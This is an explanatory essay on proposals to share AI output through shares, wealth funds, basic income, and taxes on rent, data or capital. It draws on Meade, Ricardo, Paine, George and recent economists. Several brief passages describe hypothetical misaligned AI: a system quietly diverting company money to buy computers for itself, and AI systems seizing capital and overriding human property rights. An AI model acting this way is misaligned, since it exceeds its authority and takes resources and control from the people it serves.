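# Human claims on AI output: rents, ownership shares, and what they assume about economics and alignment

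## What a claim on AI output is, and the argument for spreading such claims

A claim on AI output is an enforceable right to part of what artificial intelligence systems produce or earn. Examples include a share in an AI company, a legal entitlement to a fixed fraction of a tax on AI profits, and a contract under which a company owes someone part of its revenue. Economists, politicians and AI executives have proposed spreading such claims across whole populations. They argue that most people live on wages, and that AI may come to do most of the work that earns them. The proposals differ over who would hold the claims, who would pay for them and how much say the holders would have. They share several assumptions, most of them about economics and one about the behavior of powerful AI systems.

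Imagine that a household of two adults and a child lives on a bus driver's and a payroll clerk's salaries, together $90,000 a year. If machines came to do both jobs, and every other job either adult could do, for less than it costs to feed a person, the household could still receive money in other ways. It might own shares and live on the dividends, though if shares paid out 3 per cent of their value a year, it would need $3 million of them. It might receive a dividend from a public wealth fund, which holds shares or other assets for a whole population. The government might tax whoever now earns the money and send the household a cheque. Or a public body might allot each adult some computing power, which they could use to run AI systems for themselves or rent out. In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Huang and Manning raise the idea of a basic allocation of this kind for every citizen.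 Any of these could in principle provide the same $90,000, but the household's position under each would differ a good deal if someone later wanted to stop paying.

### Capital, rent and the other terms

Capital means the things people own that help to produce other things, such as a delivery van or a data centre full of AI chips. Furendal (2024) points out in *Collective ownership of AI* that nobody can own machine learning, which is a set of mathematical methods, but a company can own a particular system it built with them. In practice, owning AI means owning a model, the hardware it runs on, or shares in a company that has one or both.

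The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers in pay and benefits, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to owners of capital. For most of the period after the Second World War, the American labour share stayed between about 62 and 65 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why are workers feeling so stressed?* (2026). It has since dropped to a record low of 52.8 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Owners do not receive all the rest. Nearly 17 cents of each dollar of gross income covers the wearing-out of equipment and about another 10 cents goes to taxes, according to estimates in Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History*. After these deductions, profits, interest and rents have risen from about 17 per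 cent of net income in 2000 to 22.6 per cent.

Profit has two parts. The normal return is the risk-adjusted profit an investor must expect before making an investment, and economic rent is income above what is needed to bring a resource into use. Suppose a company would build a data centre only if it expected a profit of at least $8 million a year, and it earns $20 million because its rivals cannot get chips. The first $8 million is normal return and the other $12 million is rent. Korinek and Lockwood explain in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026) that a tax on the rent doesn't change the decision to build, while a tax on the normal return means fewer data centres are built. They concede that the two are hard to tell apart, because a large profit may be the reward for a large risk. If only one AI start-up in ten survives, the survivor's profit may be no more than investors needed to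 expect from a success before they would back all ten.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all economically valuable work, from driving buses to running payroll to designing vehicles. Some economists use "transformative AI" to mean much the same thing. A misaligned AI system pursues goals that its developers, owners or users did not intend. For example, a system that manages a company's money might quietly divert some of it to buy more computers for itself. Power is concentrated when a few people, firms, officials or AI systems can decide for everyone without effective checks. For example, a president and two company heads might together control every data centre and police drone, with no court or election able to remove them.

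### Income rights and control rights

An ordinary share carries an income right, the right to receive part of a company's profits, and a control right, the right to vote on what the company does. The two rights are easy to separate. Furendal notes that Meta's dual-class share structure leaves Mark Zuckerberg as controlling shareholder, chair and chief executive, so other shareholders get part of the profits but have no realistic chance of outvoting him. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim describes proposals to give citizens non-voting shares in AI companies and to give governments golden shares, which would let governments veto decisions that threaten public safety.

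Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank the main proposals by how much control each gives citizens. Under a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, citizens influence the companies only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate them. A public wealth fund adds the state's vote as a shareholder, and its right to dividends survives if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives each person an ownership stake that yields capital income, so the votes and dividends go directly to individuals rather than through the state. The proposal with the most control is machinery with a "kill switch", which would let citizens shut down capital they own, much as strikers withdraw their labour. Trammell and Ho offer it mainly to show what tangible control would look like. They say the ranking is loose, because one democratic fund that votes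 a large block of shares might give citizens more influence than millions of people with a few shares each.

An ordinary cash benefit is a sum that a government decides to pay, whereas a claim on output is a right to a fraction of it. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) point out in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that if AI is expanding the economy fast, a basic income fixed in money terms would soon be worth very little, while a stake in the capital stock would grow with the economy. A legislature can close some of that gap by tying the payment to capital income. In the paper's model, a capital tax that funds such a payment can spread after-tax income just as basic capital does. The household then has a claim on AI output, because the law entitles it to a fraction of capital income, but it still owns no capital. Growiec and colleagues suspect that the owners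 would lobby for the payment to grow more slowly than their profits, which seems likely.

### Meade's property-owning democracy

The idea is much older than AI. Thomas Paine in the 1790s and Henry George in 1879 argued that landowners owed the public something for land that nobody had made. Jackson's *Property-Owning Democracy* traces the egalitarian version of that phrase to republican writers of Paine's era and to the socialist critics of capitalism among whom the British economist James Meade worked in the mid-twentieth century. Proposals for AI followed in the 2020s. Santens's *How do we pay for universal basic income* recounts that in 2021 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a national fund to which large companies would contribute their own shares. By 2026, Weeks reports, Altman had lost some faith in fixed cash payments and favoured collective ownership "in compute or in equities".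 Berggruen and Gardels's *Universal Basic Capital* calls for everybody to have an ownership stake in AI. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders was calling for the American public to own half of the AI companies, according to Hale's *The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us* (2026). Malaysia's prime minister has since ordered a study of an AI wealth fund, according to Lowyat.NET's *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians* (2026).

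Most of the reasoning behind these plans is already in Meade's *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964). Meade began from the fact that a wage both shows employers how scarce labour is and provides the worker's income. These two functions could conflict if automation raised output per head while lowering what one extra worker adds. The wage at which everybody finds work would then fall relative to output, and the difference would go to whoever owned the machines.

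How much this matters depends on who owns property. Let q be the fraction of all personal income that people earn by working, l the richest 5 per cent's share of those earnings, and p their share of income from property. Their share of all income is then p(1 − q) + lq. For Britain in 1959, Meade estimated p at 66 per cent and l at 17 per cent. With q at 85 per cent, roughly its level at the time, the richest 5 per cent received 24 per cent of all income. If automation reduced q to 75 per cent, they would receive 29 per cent, even with p and l unchanged. If no one earned anything from work, they would receive 66 per cent. Meade found the outlook "hideous" and pictured a few enormously rich owners and a mass of footmen and kitchen maids.

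Trade unions could hold wages up, but this would mean fewer jobs or artificial limits on hours. A welfare state would do better, in Meade's view, because it could let wages fall to the level at which everyone found work and then use taxes to top up incomes. But the very steep taxes required would discourage work, saving and risk-taking, and the welfare state would not change who owned property. Meade valued property for the independence it gives as well as the income, since someone with savings can refuse a bad employer or defy an official for a while.

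Meade therefore proposed a property-owning democracy, in which ownership is so widely spread that every citizen draws a large part of their income from it. Investment trusts would pool the small holdings. Work would become more a matter of choice, and unpleasant jobs would have to pay well. To get there, he favoured, among other measures, a tax on gifts and inheritances that rose with the total a person had received over a lifetime. This would encourage the rich to leave their wealth in small parcels to people who had inherited little.

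The alternative was for the state to own the property and pay every citizen an equal "social dividend". Citizens would receive the same income, and the state could save out of its profits without raising taxes, but they would lose the independence that comes with owning property. Meade wanted some of both but admitted he did not know the best mixture. Britain had neither arrangement. Public bodies managed about 42 per cent of the country's real property, worth some £21 billion, but the national debt was £28 billion, so the state controlled much property and had no net income from it to distribute.

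Meade also saw that issuing financial claims doesn't in itself create wealth. A government could make every citizen a millionaire on paper by giving each of them £1 million of its own debt, but the taxes needed to pay the interest would leave nobody with a reason to work. Claims on AI output are likewise worth only what somebody continues to produce and pay to the holders.

### Why shares and not simply cash

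People who want the security of owning capital could buy it with a basic income. Trammell and Ho compare the choice between giving people capital and giving them cash to the choice between food stamps and cash, and they offer some reasons to give capital. People who have always lived on wages may save too little. Concentrated capital may also harm more than just the poor if it lets the wealthiest dominate politics, in which case each person's stake helps protect everyone else. And a large fund can invest in private companies that are closed to small savers.

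Huang and Manning argue that governments may not agree to a large transfer until wages have already collapsed. By then the people who need it will have little bargaining power, because employers will no longer fear their strikes and the government will no longer depend on their taxes. Huang and Manning therefore prefer "predistribution", which means spreading income-producing assets and skills beforehand. Korinek and Lockwood add that shares in AI would work as insurance. The shares pay well if AI transforms the economy, which is when wage taxes would raise little. If AI stalls, the shares pay modestly, but people still have jobs.

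The best reply comes from Trammell and Ho themselves, who point out that rich countries already make large transfers to the elderly, the disabled and the destitute, whose labour has little market value, and that nothing requires these transfers to stop. The transfers are evidence against the more fatalistic versions of the argument. They are weaker evidence about a world in which hardly anyone works, because taxes on work still fund much of them.

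### The five premises

Whichever form of claim they prefer, supporters need roughly the same five things to be true.

1. **AI takes over much of the work that pays wages.** Otherwise the household keeps its salaries and the claims are a welcome extra. Korinek and Lockwood allow that demand for some human-made goods and services may last. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, the labour share holds up in the long run if even some essential tasks still need people.

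2. **The gains appear as profit or rent that the public can capture without choking investment.** Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, calculates that AI would need to be only about five to six times as productive as existing automation for its profits to fund a basic income worth 11 per cent of GDP. So the money might well exist. Whether investors would keep building once the public took its part depends on how much of the profit is rent.

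3. **Claims can reach people who would otherwise hold none.** At present they mostly do not: the richest 10 per cent of Americans own 93 per cent of equities, according to Noema's *Address ‘Affordability’ By Spreading AI Wealth Around*. Growiec and colleagues think that people must not be able to sell or accumulate their stakes in a basic capital scheme, or its effect on inequality would collapse. That may be right, but a household that cannot sell has less of the independence Meade valued.

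4. **The claims keep up with growth and with living costs.** A fund that owns today's AI companies could end up with a small fraction of the economy if new companies do most of the growing, which is called dilution. Even a dividend that doubles buys less housing if rents triple.

5. **Whoever holds power, human or AI, goes on honouring the claims.** A share is a promise that courts, company officers and police stand behind. A future government could cancel it. So could AI systems, if they came to do the work of those people and had other plans for the money.

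The first four premises are economic or institutional, and economists can argue about them with data on wages, taxes and share prices. The fifth contains the alignment assumption. Korinek and Lockwood model an economy in which an AI entity owns all the capital and humans live on the tax it pays, which assumes that a government can still collect the tax. Growiec and colleagues are more explicit. They describe an outcome in which AI systems disregard human property rights, seize the capital and set human incomes wherever they like, "potentially at zero", and state that all their policy analysis assumes the world has avoided this. If that assumption is wrong, it makes no difference whether the household chose the shares, the fund, the cheque or the computing power.

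## Economic rent and the comparison between AI and land

Land is the standard example of something that earns economic rent, and people who want AI companies to pay the public often compare AI to it. They argue that a tax on rent is efficient because it doesn't discourage production, and that AI companies owe the public something because they built their products out of things that belonged to everybody. Both arguments support the same tax on land, but with AI they mostly apply to different parts of the business.

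### Ricardo's three plots

The English economist David Ricardo, in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), traced rent to differences in the quality of land. Suppose three plots, farmed with the same labour and equipment, yield 100, 80 and 60 quarters of corn after feeding the labourers. (A quarter is an old measure of grain, and Ricardo's own plots yielded 100, 90 and 80.) While land as good as the first plot is plentiful, nobody pays to use it. As the population grows, farmers turn to the second plot. A farmer will now pay up to 20 quarters for the first, because that leaves him 80, as much as he would get from the second plot rent-free. When the third plot comes into use, the rent rises to 40 on the first and 20 on the second. The rent of a plot is its yield minus the yield of the worst plot in use.

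In Ricardo's theory, rent results from high corn prices and does not affect them. If every landlord stopped charging rent, he thought, corn would cost the same, and some farmers could live like gentlemen on the money they kept.

If the government takes half of all rent, it collects 20 quarters from the owner of the first plot, 10 from the owner of the second and nothing from the owner of the third. The first owner can't pass the tax on, because a tenant charged more than 40 would move to the third plot. The owner would also lose the remaining 20 quarters by leaving the land empty, so all three plots stay in use. Ricardo added that the tax wouldn't deter anyone from clearing a fourth, poorer plot, since it would yield no rent and therefore no tax.

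This works only if the tax falls on bare land. What farmers call rent usually covers buildings and drains as well. Suppose a landlord receives 55 quarters, 40 for the land and 15 for a barn, and the government takes half the total. The barn now brings in 7.5 quarters, and if a barn is worth building only when it brings in at least 12, landlords stop building barns. Ricardo expected this part of the tax to raise the price of corn. Landlords would also avoid it, for example by lending tenants the money to put up the buildings themselves.

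Even a perfect land tax, which doesn't change the amount of land, makes someone worse off. If a plot earns $20,000 a year in rent and buyers want a 5 per cent return, it sells for $400,000. A permanent tax of half the rent cuts the price to $200,000, and whoever owns the plot when the government announces the tax bears the whole loss. That owner may have bought it last week out of wages and never collected the rent that the tax was supposed to recover. Someone who buys AI shares at today's prices is in much the same position.

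### Paine's ground rent and George's single tax

Thomas Paine made the moral case for charging landowners twenty years before Ricardo's book. In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), he held that the earth in its natural state was everyone's common property. Whoever cultivates land owns the improvement, but nobody can separate the improvement from the ground, so people came to treat both as private. He concluded that every owner of cultivated land owes the community a "ground-rent" for the land itself.

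Paine proposed a 10 per cent tax on inherited property to finance a national fund. The fund would pay everyone a lump sum at 21 and a yearly sum from the age of 50, as Vipra recounts in *AI automation is enclosure* (2025). Paine insisted that this was justice and not charity. By Ricardo's standard the tax was rough, because it fell on buildings as well as land.

The American writer Henry George, whose *Progress and Poverty* appeared in 1879, proposed "to abolish all taxation save that upon land values," as quoted in Post's *Outlines of Lectures*. George blamed lasting poverty in rich cities on the private capture of those values, and thought a single tax on them could fund the whole government, as Econlib's review of the book explains. The point is clearer with city land than with farmland, since an empty lot beside a new railway station may triple in value while its owner does nothing. George's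 followers have proposed sharing out land revenue as a citizen's dividend, an equal payment to everyone. Sam Altman's 2021 plan for AI also included taxes on land and large companies.

### Which parts of AI resemble land

An AI company needs a site, a power supply, chips, data and a trained model, and these don't all earn the same kind of income. The kind of income each earns depends on whether a higher price would increase its supply. If it never would, the income is lasting rent. If supply would grow after a few years, the owners are earning a temporary scarcity profit, which economists call a quasi-rent because it looks like rent until supply catches up.

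| Part of AI | Is supply fixed? | Can competitors reproduce it? | What the income mostly is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre sites | Yes, in a given location | No, though they can use worse sites | Lasting rent |
| Grid connections | For some years | Yes, with new lines or their own power stations | Temporary scarcity profit |
| Radio spectrum | Yes | No | Lasting rent, unless the holder already paid for it at auction |
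| Unique datasets | Yes for past records | Sometimes, with a substitute | Lasting rent if there is no substitute |
| Advanced chips | In the short run | Yes, slowly and at great cost | Temporary scarcity profit on top of a normal return |
| Model weights | No | Often within about a year | A brief scarcity profit, then a normal return or a loss |
| Market power | Depends on barriers to entry | Only if they get past the barriers | Rent for as long as the barriers last |
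| Humanity's accumulated writing | Yes, but everyone can use it at once | They don't need to | Little rent while access is open |

The comparison with land fits data-centre sites easily because they are land. A plot near a power station and a fibre-optic cable is worth more to a data-centre company than a plot in a desert, and its owner usually built neither. When connections are scarce, a grid connection looks similar, because a company that has one can run its chips while its rival waits in a queue. But utilities can build more lines, and a heavy tax on the income from connections would give companies less reason to pay for them.

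Korinek and Lockwood add radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites and deposits of rare earths, which are needed for computer hardware. Nobody can manufacture more spectrum. Rare earths are a less clear case, because the known deposits are fixed but a high price leads people to look for more. Korinek and Lockwood also mention unique datasets. A hospital group's records from 1990 to 2020 are fixed in the way land is, and taxing the income from them can't reduce their number. But hospitals that expect the same tax on future records have less reason to keep good ones.

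AI chips are scarce, but chipmakers can respond to high rents by supplying many more of them, which landowners cannot do with land. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the research institute's findings, reports that demand for chips still exceeds supply. It also reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, a type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 per cent more than in the previous quarter. Because the newer chips were also more powerful, the total computing power shipped doubled.

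**Model weights** are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them can run the model. Ricardo wrote that machines would earn rent if each year's new machines were less efficient than the old ones, because the owners of the old machines would then be like the owners of the best land. New AI models are far better than old ones, so this condition does not hold for model weights.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, reported the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

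If a company spends 20 cents to answer a question with its model and charges 30 cents, the 10-cent margin has to repay the cost of training before any of it counts as rent. If prices fall at the average rate, customers can get the same performance a year later for about 2.3 cents. At that price, the company loses money on every question its model answers, even though it still owns the weights.

Costs fall faster when a capability is new, by 66 per cent a quarter when a model first reaches a given level and by 32 per cent two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition and better technology drive the price down. That premium would be a temporary scarcity profit, but the figures don't prove that it exists, since better chips and software could cut prices 13-fold without changing profit margins. Estimates of the pace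 also vary considerably. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly declines of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. All of these figures imply that companies can't keep charging the same price for the same capability from one year to the next.

**Market power** could still let a company earn rent year after year if it always released the next model first and collected a short-lived premium on each. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* takes the Epoch figures to mean that a lead may be too brief for large profits. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, instead takes them to mean that open models, which anyone can download, threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because the leaders' own models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance.

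The gap between competitors has been small. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* put the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier. In March 2026 four companies were within 25 points of one another on a leaderboard based on users' votes, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. On the leaderboard's chess-style scale, a 25-point lead means that users prefer the higher-rated model about 54 per cent of the time. Gaps this small seem unlikely to produce much lasting rent. However, Stanford HAI also found that the gap between open and closed models had reopened in 2025, and a company that used its own AI to stay well ahead of everyone else could earn lasting rent.

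**Humanity's accumulated writing** seems the most like land of the things considered here. No AI company made it, and nobody can add to what people wrote before 2020. But two companies can train on the same encyclopedia, while they can't build on the same plot. Ricardo pointed out that brewers and dyers pay nothing for air because there is enough for everyone. Similarly, text that every company can copy gives none of them an advantage, and competition passes most of the benefit on to customers. Text earns rent once somebody can restrict access to it. Reddit and Twitter have restricted the mining of their sites, Vipra notes, and OpenAI has signed licensing deals with the Associated Press and Shutterstock. When a platform restricts access, the rent goes to the platform and not necessarily to the people who wrote the posts.

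If competition keeps pushing the price of models towards their cost, more of the lasting rent should go to the owners of sites, spectrum and minerals. An ordinary land tax might then collect more of that rent than a special tax on AI companies. However, landed aristocracies have declined before when the rest of the economy outgrew them.

### Payment for common inputs

The argument that AI companies owe something for the world's writing is closer to Paine's than to Ricardo's, and it doesn't require showing that the writing earns rent in Ricardo's sense. Vipra compares AI to the enclosure of English land, 8.9 per cent of which was fenced off as private property between 1793 and 1815, ending villagers' rights to graze animals and gather food there. Vipra argues that people hold in common the capacity to earn a living with their minds, and that AI companies owe everyone rent because they are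 privatising that capacity without paying for it.

The proposed **data rent** is a charge per gigabyte of training data, paid into a fund that may only finance a basic income. The proposal uses data as a proxy for intellectual capacity because almost everyone produces some data and nobody can value one person's contribution. Vipra concedes that the proxy would fail if companies learned to train good models on little data.

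The comparison with enclosure is weak in one respect, because a fence stopped villagers from grazing their cows, while translators can still translate but may find that nobody pays them for it. The loss may be as bad for the translators. Yet people have always lost income to cheaper competitors, and we don't usually think those competitors owe them rent. Vipra's best answer is that this competitor was trained on the translators' own work.

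Vipra uses "rent" in its everyday sense, as the price of temporary access to something, and sees an advantage in companies owing it even when they make no profit. That is a drawback for efficiency, because a charge per gigabyte falls on a start-up that barely breaks even as well as on the market leader, like a land tax that also falls on land barely worth farming. Vipra suggests that governments might set the rate by working backwards from the basic income they want to pay, and accepts that this could have unintended effects on the supply of AI.

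In *The AI Dividend* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Raghavan propose charging for output instead. Under this **AI dividend**, large companies would pay $0.001 for every word their AI generates, and the US Commerce Department would divide the money equally among all residents every few months. In return, companies would get a licence to train on public data. They predict that each person would receive a couple of hundred dollars a year. Paying $200 to each of about 330 million people would take $66 billion a year, which is the fee on 66 trillion words.

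AI companies price text in tokens, or fragments of words, and 1,000 tokens make roughly 750 words, so the fee comes to about $750 per million tokens. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million tokens of output, according to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*, so the fee would be more than 37 times the price. Companies would sell far fewer words with the fee added, which would shrink the dividend. A charge set as a percentage of revenue would at least fall as prices fall.

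A **presumptive commons-rent tax** would tax the profits themselves. The tax authority would presume that some fraction, perhaps half, of the rent from a highly capable AI system came from common data. A company could lower that fraction by showing that it had licensed its data fairly and that this data had produced the system's abilities. Independent auditors would check the evidence. If a company earned $8 billion in rent and could show this for a quarter of its data, the taxable amount would fall from $4 billion to $3 billion. The company has the records, so it makes sense to require it to produce them. But the starting figure of half is a guess, and someone must still establish that the $8 billion is rent.

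Contributors might also take **equity**. A nurses' union, for example, could license its members' case notes to an AI company in return for 1 per cent of the company's shares. The shares would pay out only if the company did well, so they wouldn't raise the cost of producing one more answer, but the nurses would get nothing if it failed. This is harder to arrange for writing that companies have already used, because nobody can trace most of the contributors. The equity would then go to everyone, which is roughly what Senator Sanders uses the common-knowledge argument to support.

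It is hard to measure what people contributed under any of these schemes. Schneier and Raghavan say that tracing each output to its sources would be difficult and invasive, and that paying by volume would reward people for producing endless drivel. Equal payments avoid both problems, but they don't settle how much the public should receive in total. A language model is worthless without data, but it is also worthless without chips. If that entitled the suppliers of data to all of the profit, it would entitle the suppliers of chips to all of it too.

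*Defending Paine’s agrarian justice and the “Ground-rent”* addresses a similar objection to Paine's plan, that natural resources contribute too little to the value of what people produce for a ground rent to fund it. It argues that the ground rent justifies taxing more than the value of the resources themselves. A defender of data rent could say the same, but the more the tax exceeds the value of the common input, the more it looks like an ordinary tax on business.

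Contributors also live in every country, and several readers of the AI dividend essay asked why only Americans should be paid. Schneier and Raghavan had proposed that each country charge for the AI used within its borders, much like existing value-added taxes, and pay its own residents. This is practical, but it makes people's payments depend on how much AI others in their country buy. A Kenyan and a Canadian who had written equally useful things would receive very different amounts. Vipra leaves the international question open and warns that a global data rent could encourage countries to collect too much data.

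AI companies can also point out that most of the data sat on the internet for years before anyone made a useful product from it. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Investors have no guarantee of getting that money back. Their risk doesn't cancel any debt to the public, just as a farmer's hard work didn't cancel the ground rent Paine said was owed. But it does limit how much of the profit anyone can take and still expect companies to build the next model.

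### Telling rent from a reward for risk

Korinek and Lockwood set out the case for heavy taxes on rent with a simple model of an economy without labour. Output is

Y = A K^γ F^(1−γ)

where K is capital that people can build more of, F is a fixed factor such as land, A is productivity and γ is a number between 0 and 1. In a competitive market the owners of F receive the fraction 1 − γ of output. If γ is 0.7, that is 30 per cent. A tax on this income merely transfers it, because F stays the same size, which isn't true of K. The same logic covers monopoly profits above the level that investors needed, and Korinek and Lockwood say that rates on rents a government can identify could approach 100 per cent.

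They also consider a government that can't tell K from F and must tax both at one rate. If it can't raise all the revenue it needs from taxes on consumption, that rate should be higher than it would be without a fixed factor, and higher still if a few people own most of F. So imperfect measurement is a reason for a compromise rate and doesn't rule out the tax.

In theory, a cash-flow tax can separate economic rent from the return investors require without anyone having to label them. A company deducts the full cost of an investment at once, can't deduct interest, and receives a refund if the result is a loss. Suppose ten AI start-ups spend $100 million each, nine fail, and a year later the tenth takes in $1.1 billion. Investors as a group have put in $1 billion and earned 10 per cent. If they required a 10 per cent return, there is no rent, even though the surviving company shows a profit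 of $1 billion.

An ordinary 50 per cent tax on that profit takes $500 million. The investors get back only $600 million of their $1 billion, and would not have invested had they expected this. Under a 50 per cent cash-flow tax, the government in effect pays half of everyone's costs, or $500 million, and later collects half of the survivor's takings, or $550 million. The investors put in the other $500 million and get back $550 million, so they still earn 10 per cent. If the survivor had taken in $2.1 billion, the extra $1 billion would have been rent, and the government would have received half of it.

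The government in this example has to refund $450 million to nine failed AI companies, which few finance ministers would want to defend. Korinek and Lockwood say that this equal treatment of gains and losses is difficult to implement. Without the refunds, the tax falls on the reward for risk as well as on rent, and the authorities must again guess what investors expected before they knew which company would survive.

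Governments tax rents much less than economists recommend, which Korinek and Lockwood attribute both to politics and to rents being hard to identify. They think trying to tax rents will become more worthwhile if labour's share of income falls, although they expect other taxes to raise most of the revenue, first on consumption and later on AI-owned capital. A government in a hurry may be tempted to tax whatever profits it can see. This works once, because owners will keep existing data centres running as long as they cover their running costs, but investors who expect to be taxed the same way will have less reason to build new ones.

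## How income could move from workers to owners of capital

A share in AI profits can replace wages only if the profits are large enough. For two centuries machines have taken over one kind of work after another, yet workers have kept receiving more than half of all income. Economists disagree about whether AI will break this pattern, mostly because they disagree about how much machines can produce without people.

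### When more capital earns a smaller share

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms swap labour for capital. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 5 per cent more machines per worker, the elasticity is 0.5. If they use 20 per cent more, it is 2. A standard production function with a constant elasticity σ is

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

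Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and a is the weight on capital. If capital and labour each earn what they add to output, the capital share is

aK^ρ / [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]

Suppose a is 0.4 and the economy starts with one unit of capital per worker, so owners receive 40 per cent of income. Then capital per worker rises to 100 units and nothing else changes.

| | Output per worker | Wage | Capital income per worker | Capital share |
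|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| Elasticity 0.5 | 166 | 164 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Elasticity 1 | 631 | 379 | 252 | 40% |
| Elasticity 2 | 2,116 | 276 | 1,840 | 87% |

When the elasticity is below 1, capital and labour are gross complements. The hundredth machine is nearly useless because no worker is free to operate it, and owners earn less in total from a hundred machines than they did from one. When the elasticity is above 1, capital and labour are gross substitutes. Extra machines stay productive, and the owners' share of income grows as they accumulate more. Wages rise in every row, and at elasticity 2 they more than quadruple even as the workers' share drops from 60 to 13 per cent. A falling labour share therefore does not prove that workers are getting poorer, though they may still lose out when they bid against owners for things like land.

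### Piketty, wrong and then right

Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used this distinction in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025) to argue that AI could make inequality grow without limit. They start from Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to increase from one generation to the next until something like a large war interrupts it. Piketty's reason was that the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns on what they save.

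This widens the gap in incomes only if capital keeps its share of income as it accumulates, and Trammell and Patel think that historically it would not have kept it. They compare owners of capital to a few people who own all the oases in a desert. If each of them keeps digging wells until the desert is a swamp, they have far more water to sell, but the price falls so much that together they earn less.

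Most of the evidence suggests that capital has not easily replaced labour. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found this to be true, at least in the United States. Inventors have worked mainly on saving labour, which suggests that labour was the scarce ingredient. If capital could have sustained growth by itself, each technological advance should have permanently raised the growth rate, but the leading economies have grown fairly steadily for centuries. Piketty's evidence to the contrary came from Britain and France, where both the capital stock and the capital share dipped in the mid-twentieth century. Trammell and Patel point out that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time, and that the pattern may reverse if one leaves out housing, which doesn't need workers to be useful.

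Capital accumulation has been self-correcting because capital needs workers to be useful, and full automation would remove that constraint. Full automation here means that machines are plentiful and could make every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still work, perhaps for high wages, but a robot would be useful with or without a worker. Capital's share of income would then rise towards 100 per cent, and differences in what people own would turn into differences in what they earn.

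### Who owns the capital now

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everybody has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. It equals the average gap between two people picked at random, divided by twice the mean. Trammell and Patel put the American Gini at 0.42 for income before redistribution, so the incomes of two people picked at random differ on average by 84 per cent of the mean. The Gini for wealth is 0.75, and about a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own.

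Ownership of shares in public companies has an estimated Gini coefficient above 0.9. The richest 1 per cent own 54 per cent of these shares, the next 9 per cent own 39 per cent, and the poorer half of the population owns 1 per cent. About half of this poorer group's assets are real estate, typically a home or part of one. An ordinary house isn't used to make chips or robots, and billionaires are unlikely to bid for it, so owning a home may give a family very little claim on AI output.

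If everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return after full automation, the income Gini might settle at, say, 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But some people will save more than others, and without wages to narrow the gap, their incomes would keep growing relative to everyone else's. The rich may also earn higher returns, because many fast-growing companies sell shares only to founders, staff and large investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent today. Trammell and Patel attribute this partly to technology that outsiders find hard to value, which makes small investors wary of paying full price.

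The trend in private ownership is weaker support than the rest. In a 2026 conversation on Patel's podcast, Trammell said that well over 80 per cent of the market value of larger American companies is still public, and guessed that buying a slice of the whole economy will keep getting easier. OpenAI and Anthropic both looked likely to sell shares to the public soon. The saving argument doesn't depend on this trend, because even with identical returns, a family that spends its dividends will fall behind one that reinvests them, and new companies may dilute its stake.

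Poor countries face a similar problem. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones, because imported machinery could make their underused workers much more productive. If machines no longer need workers, Trammell and Patel expect countries' relative incomes to stay roughly in proportion to the capital they start with.

### The global capital tax and its critics

Trammell and Patel conclude that a global and steeply progressive tax on capital, or at least on the income from it, is essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. Taxing land and other natural resources would be more efficient, but these earn only about 5 per cent of world income, so a tax on them could raise no more than that. They would accept the slower growth that a capital tax would cause.

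The tax has to be global because owners can direct new investment elsewhere. If capital earns 5 per cent a year and its owner sends all the proceeds to a low-tax country, that country will hold twice as much capital as the high-tax one after about a decade. If capital earns 100 per cent a year, this takes less than a year. Robot factories could also be built in places with few people, since they wouldn't need local workers. A tax haven that attracted enough of them might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel call their hope that countries will coordinate tenuous.

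They have since qualified the word "only". In notes added to the essay, they grant that a tax on consumption could also equalise what people have to spend. A flat one, paid out equally to everyone, wouldn't even discourage saving. However, it would leave the capital itself in few hands, and the rich might postpone their spending until a friendlier government cut the rate. So a household that only wants an income doesn't strictly need a capital tax, while one that also wants a say over the machines might. (Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objects that misaligned AI systems might not respect anyone's property, taxed or untaxed.)

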